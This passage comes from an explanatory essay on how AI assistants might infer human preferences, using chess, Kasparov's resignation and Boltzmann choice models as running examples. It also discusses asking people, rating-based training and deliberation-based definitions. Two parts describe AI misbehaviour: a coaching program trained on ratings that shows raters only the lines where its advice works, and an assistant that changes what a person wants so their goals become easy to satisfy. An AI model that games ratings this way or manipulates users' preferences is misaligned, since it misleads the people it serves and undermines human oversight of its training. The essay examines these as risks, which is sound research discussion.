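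These results are good evidence that people work backwards from some model of how others choose, but weaker evidence about which model they use. For sweets, two other rules that allow for chance gave almost the same correlation as the Boltzmann rule. For shocks, a rule based on a single feature of the choice matched 21 of 39 participants' rankings better than the full model did, and the best feature varied from person to person. Participants also agreed less with each other about shocks than about sweets.

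The imaginary choosers had no real preferences, so the experiments can't show whether anyone's inferences were correct. The researchers also gave no information about which sweets people usually like. In ordinary life, observers may fill that gap with their own tastes. In one study they cite, people's own views of political candidates affected their judgements of what other voters thought of those candidates, even when those voters had voted differently. A machine that copied human assumptions might copy this habit too.

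### Asking people what they want

An assistant can also ask people what they want. Shah told Filan that watching people would supply much less than a fifth of the information he would want an assistant to use. He imagined an assistant designing a city. It would read about earlier designs, survey the future residents, and regularly show its plans to the person in charge. It would also explain its reasons, so that the person could correct mistaken assumptions as well as the plans based on them.

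The value of asking depends on how unsure the assistant is. If it is 99 per cent sure that the chess player wants to win, choosing A for him does an average harm of 0.0085 of a win, so a question is worth asking only if the interruption does less harm than that. The observer that saw five captures put the odds at 2.3 to 1 that he wants to lose. Its best choice without asking is to give away the queen, which does an average harm of about 0.26 of a win. A truthful answer would be worth about thirty times as much to this observer as in the first case.

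Both figures assume that the answer is truthful and that the player understands his own aims. Answers are also behaviour, so the observer needs an error model for them too. A player who has taken a bribe will say that he was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that honest people are unreliable too, because they have partial blind spots about their own biases. Asking "what did you expect to happen after you took the knight?" may reveal more than asking whether he wanted to win, because the observer can check his answer against the position and his earlier games.

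Ratings fail when people can't see what they ought to penalise, as with the stolen restaurant reservation. They can also fail when everything is visible, as on a chessboard. Suppose a coaching program recommends either move A or move B, and players who search only a few moves ahead rate its advice. B looks better to them by 0.25, so with β = 2 they prefer it 62 per cent of the time. A program trained on these ratings will learn to recommend B, the losing move, and asking the players how confident they are won't help.

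Showing players how B loses before they rate it would help a lot. Once they know the true chances, they prefer A 83 per cent of the time. But whoever chooses which lines to show them can steer their ratings. If the program selects the lines and its training rewards high ratings, it could show only those in which its recommendation works.

A capable assistant could go further and change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can be the best policy for an assistant that is unsure of someone's goals, even if it thinks the new goals are unlikely to count as the person's own. It only needs to find goals that are very easy to satisfy and do little harm to the original ones. They propose detecting this manipulation by checking whether the assistant has put the person in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. This check requires already knowing the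 reward function. By the same definition, an assistant that leaves an imperfect person alone also overrides their preferences, because it could have made their behaviour more rational.

### Preferences built from reasons

All these methods are meant to infer the reward function behind a person's errors. Tan and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong goal. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons. People build their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health, and they may weigh these differently in different situations.

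One model divides a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, then tries to combine the results into a ranking, and finally decides what to do. The second stage may leave some options unranked. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If they were exactly equal, adding a small sum of money to one should make it the better option, but when they are unranked it may not. An ordinary reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

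The player who likes beautiful sacrifices shows how preferences can depend on the situation. In an exhibition he chooses the sacrifice over the safe move, so by the earlier calculation a beautiful win must be worth more than 1.36 ordinary wins to him. In a title match he chooses the safe move, so a beautiful win must be worth less than that. An observer that assumes one fixed value has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, even though the player may have intended both.

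A reward function can fit both choices if the value of beauty depends on the event, but that doesn't predict what the player will do in a charity match or in front of his pupils. An observer that knew his reasons, perhaps that he owes spectators a show and his sponsors a title, would have a better chance of predicting this. Tan and colleagues suggest that language models could help, because they have learned from human writing how people use evaluative words.

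Tan and colleagues' criticism changes what an observer should infer from the player's move, but the observer still needs a model of what counts as an error. The player can misjudge whether the sacrifice works, weigh his values badly when he is tired, or pick up the wrong piece, and an observer inferring his values from his move has to allow for all three mistakes. Tan and colleagues would use resource rationality for this, and would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. They also accept that reward functions can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A tournament game is probably one of these tasks.

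One proposal for assistants with broader tasks is to replace matching a person's preferences with meeting standards that suit the assistant's role and are negotiated by the people affected. This would make the Kasparov example easier. A chess assistant could have the job of finding the soundest move unless its user asks for something else. It would then play 45...Qe3 without having to work out whether Kasparov wanted to lose. But people's requests can contain mistakes too. If a parent asks for a gentle move against a child and describes one that would win by force, the assistant still has to infer what the parent meant.

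### Defining wants by deliberation

Christiano would define what a person wants as, roughly, what they would conclude after thinking for a long time under good conditions. His imaginary table of a person's whole behaviour includes these conclusions, because years of careful thought are among the experiences it covers. The observer would only have to find the right entry in the table, without dividing the person's behaviour into wants and errors.

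The right entry for Kasparov's resignation is fairly easy to describe. If he had had a night to study the position with a team of analysts, he would presumably have decided to play on. The method also covers mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, which the regret assumption does not cover.

Someone still has to choose which entry in the table to use. The table records what a person would conclude after ten years with a good library and honest friends, and also after ten years with a cult. Preferring the first conclusion means judging that the cult would lead the person into error, so we can't say what counts as an error without saying what counts as good deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly object that reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which someone's principles and particular judgements agree after reflection, is underdefined and disputed.

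The best reply is that people may agree more easily about good conditions for thinking than about particular choices. Most would include sleep, accurate information and freedom from threats. The observer would then need a much shorter list of assumptions than a list of every human bias, which nobody could write. The person could also improve the conditions while deliberating, for example by asking to hear from critics. But someone who is easily taken in by bad arguments may ask for more of them, and longer deliberation would then make the result worse.

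Nobody can give a person ten years to think about each decision, so an assistant would have to predict what the person would conclude. Its training data would contain many ordinary choices and very few examples of such long deliberation. Analysts could check a prediction about Kasparov by showing him the draw and asking whether he would still resign. For the smoker who says she wants to stop, there is no agreement on how long she would have to think, or in whose company, before her answer would settle the matter.
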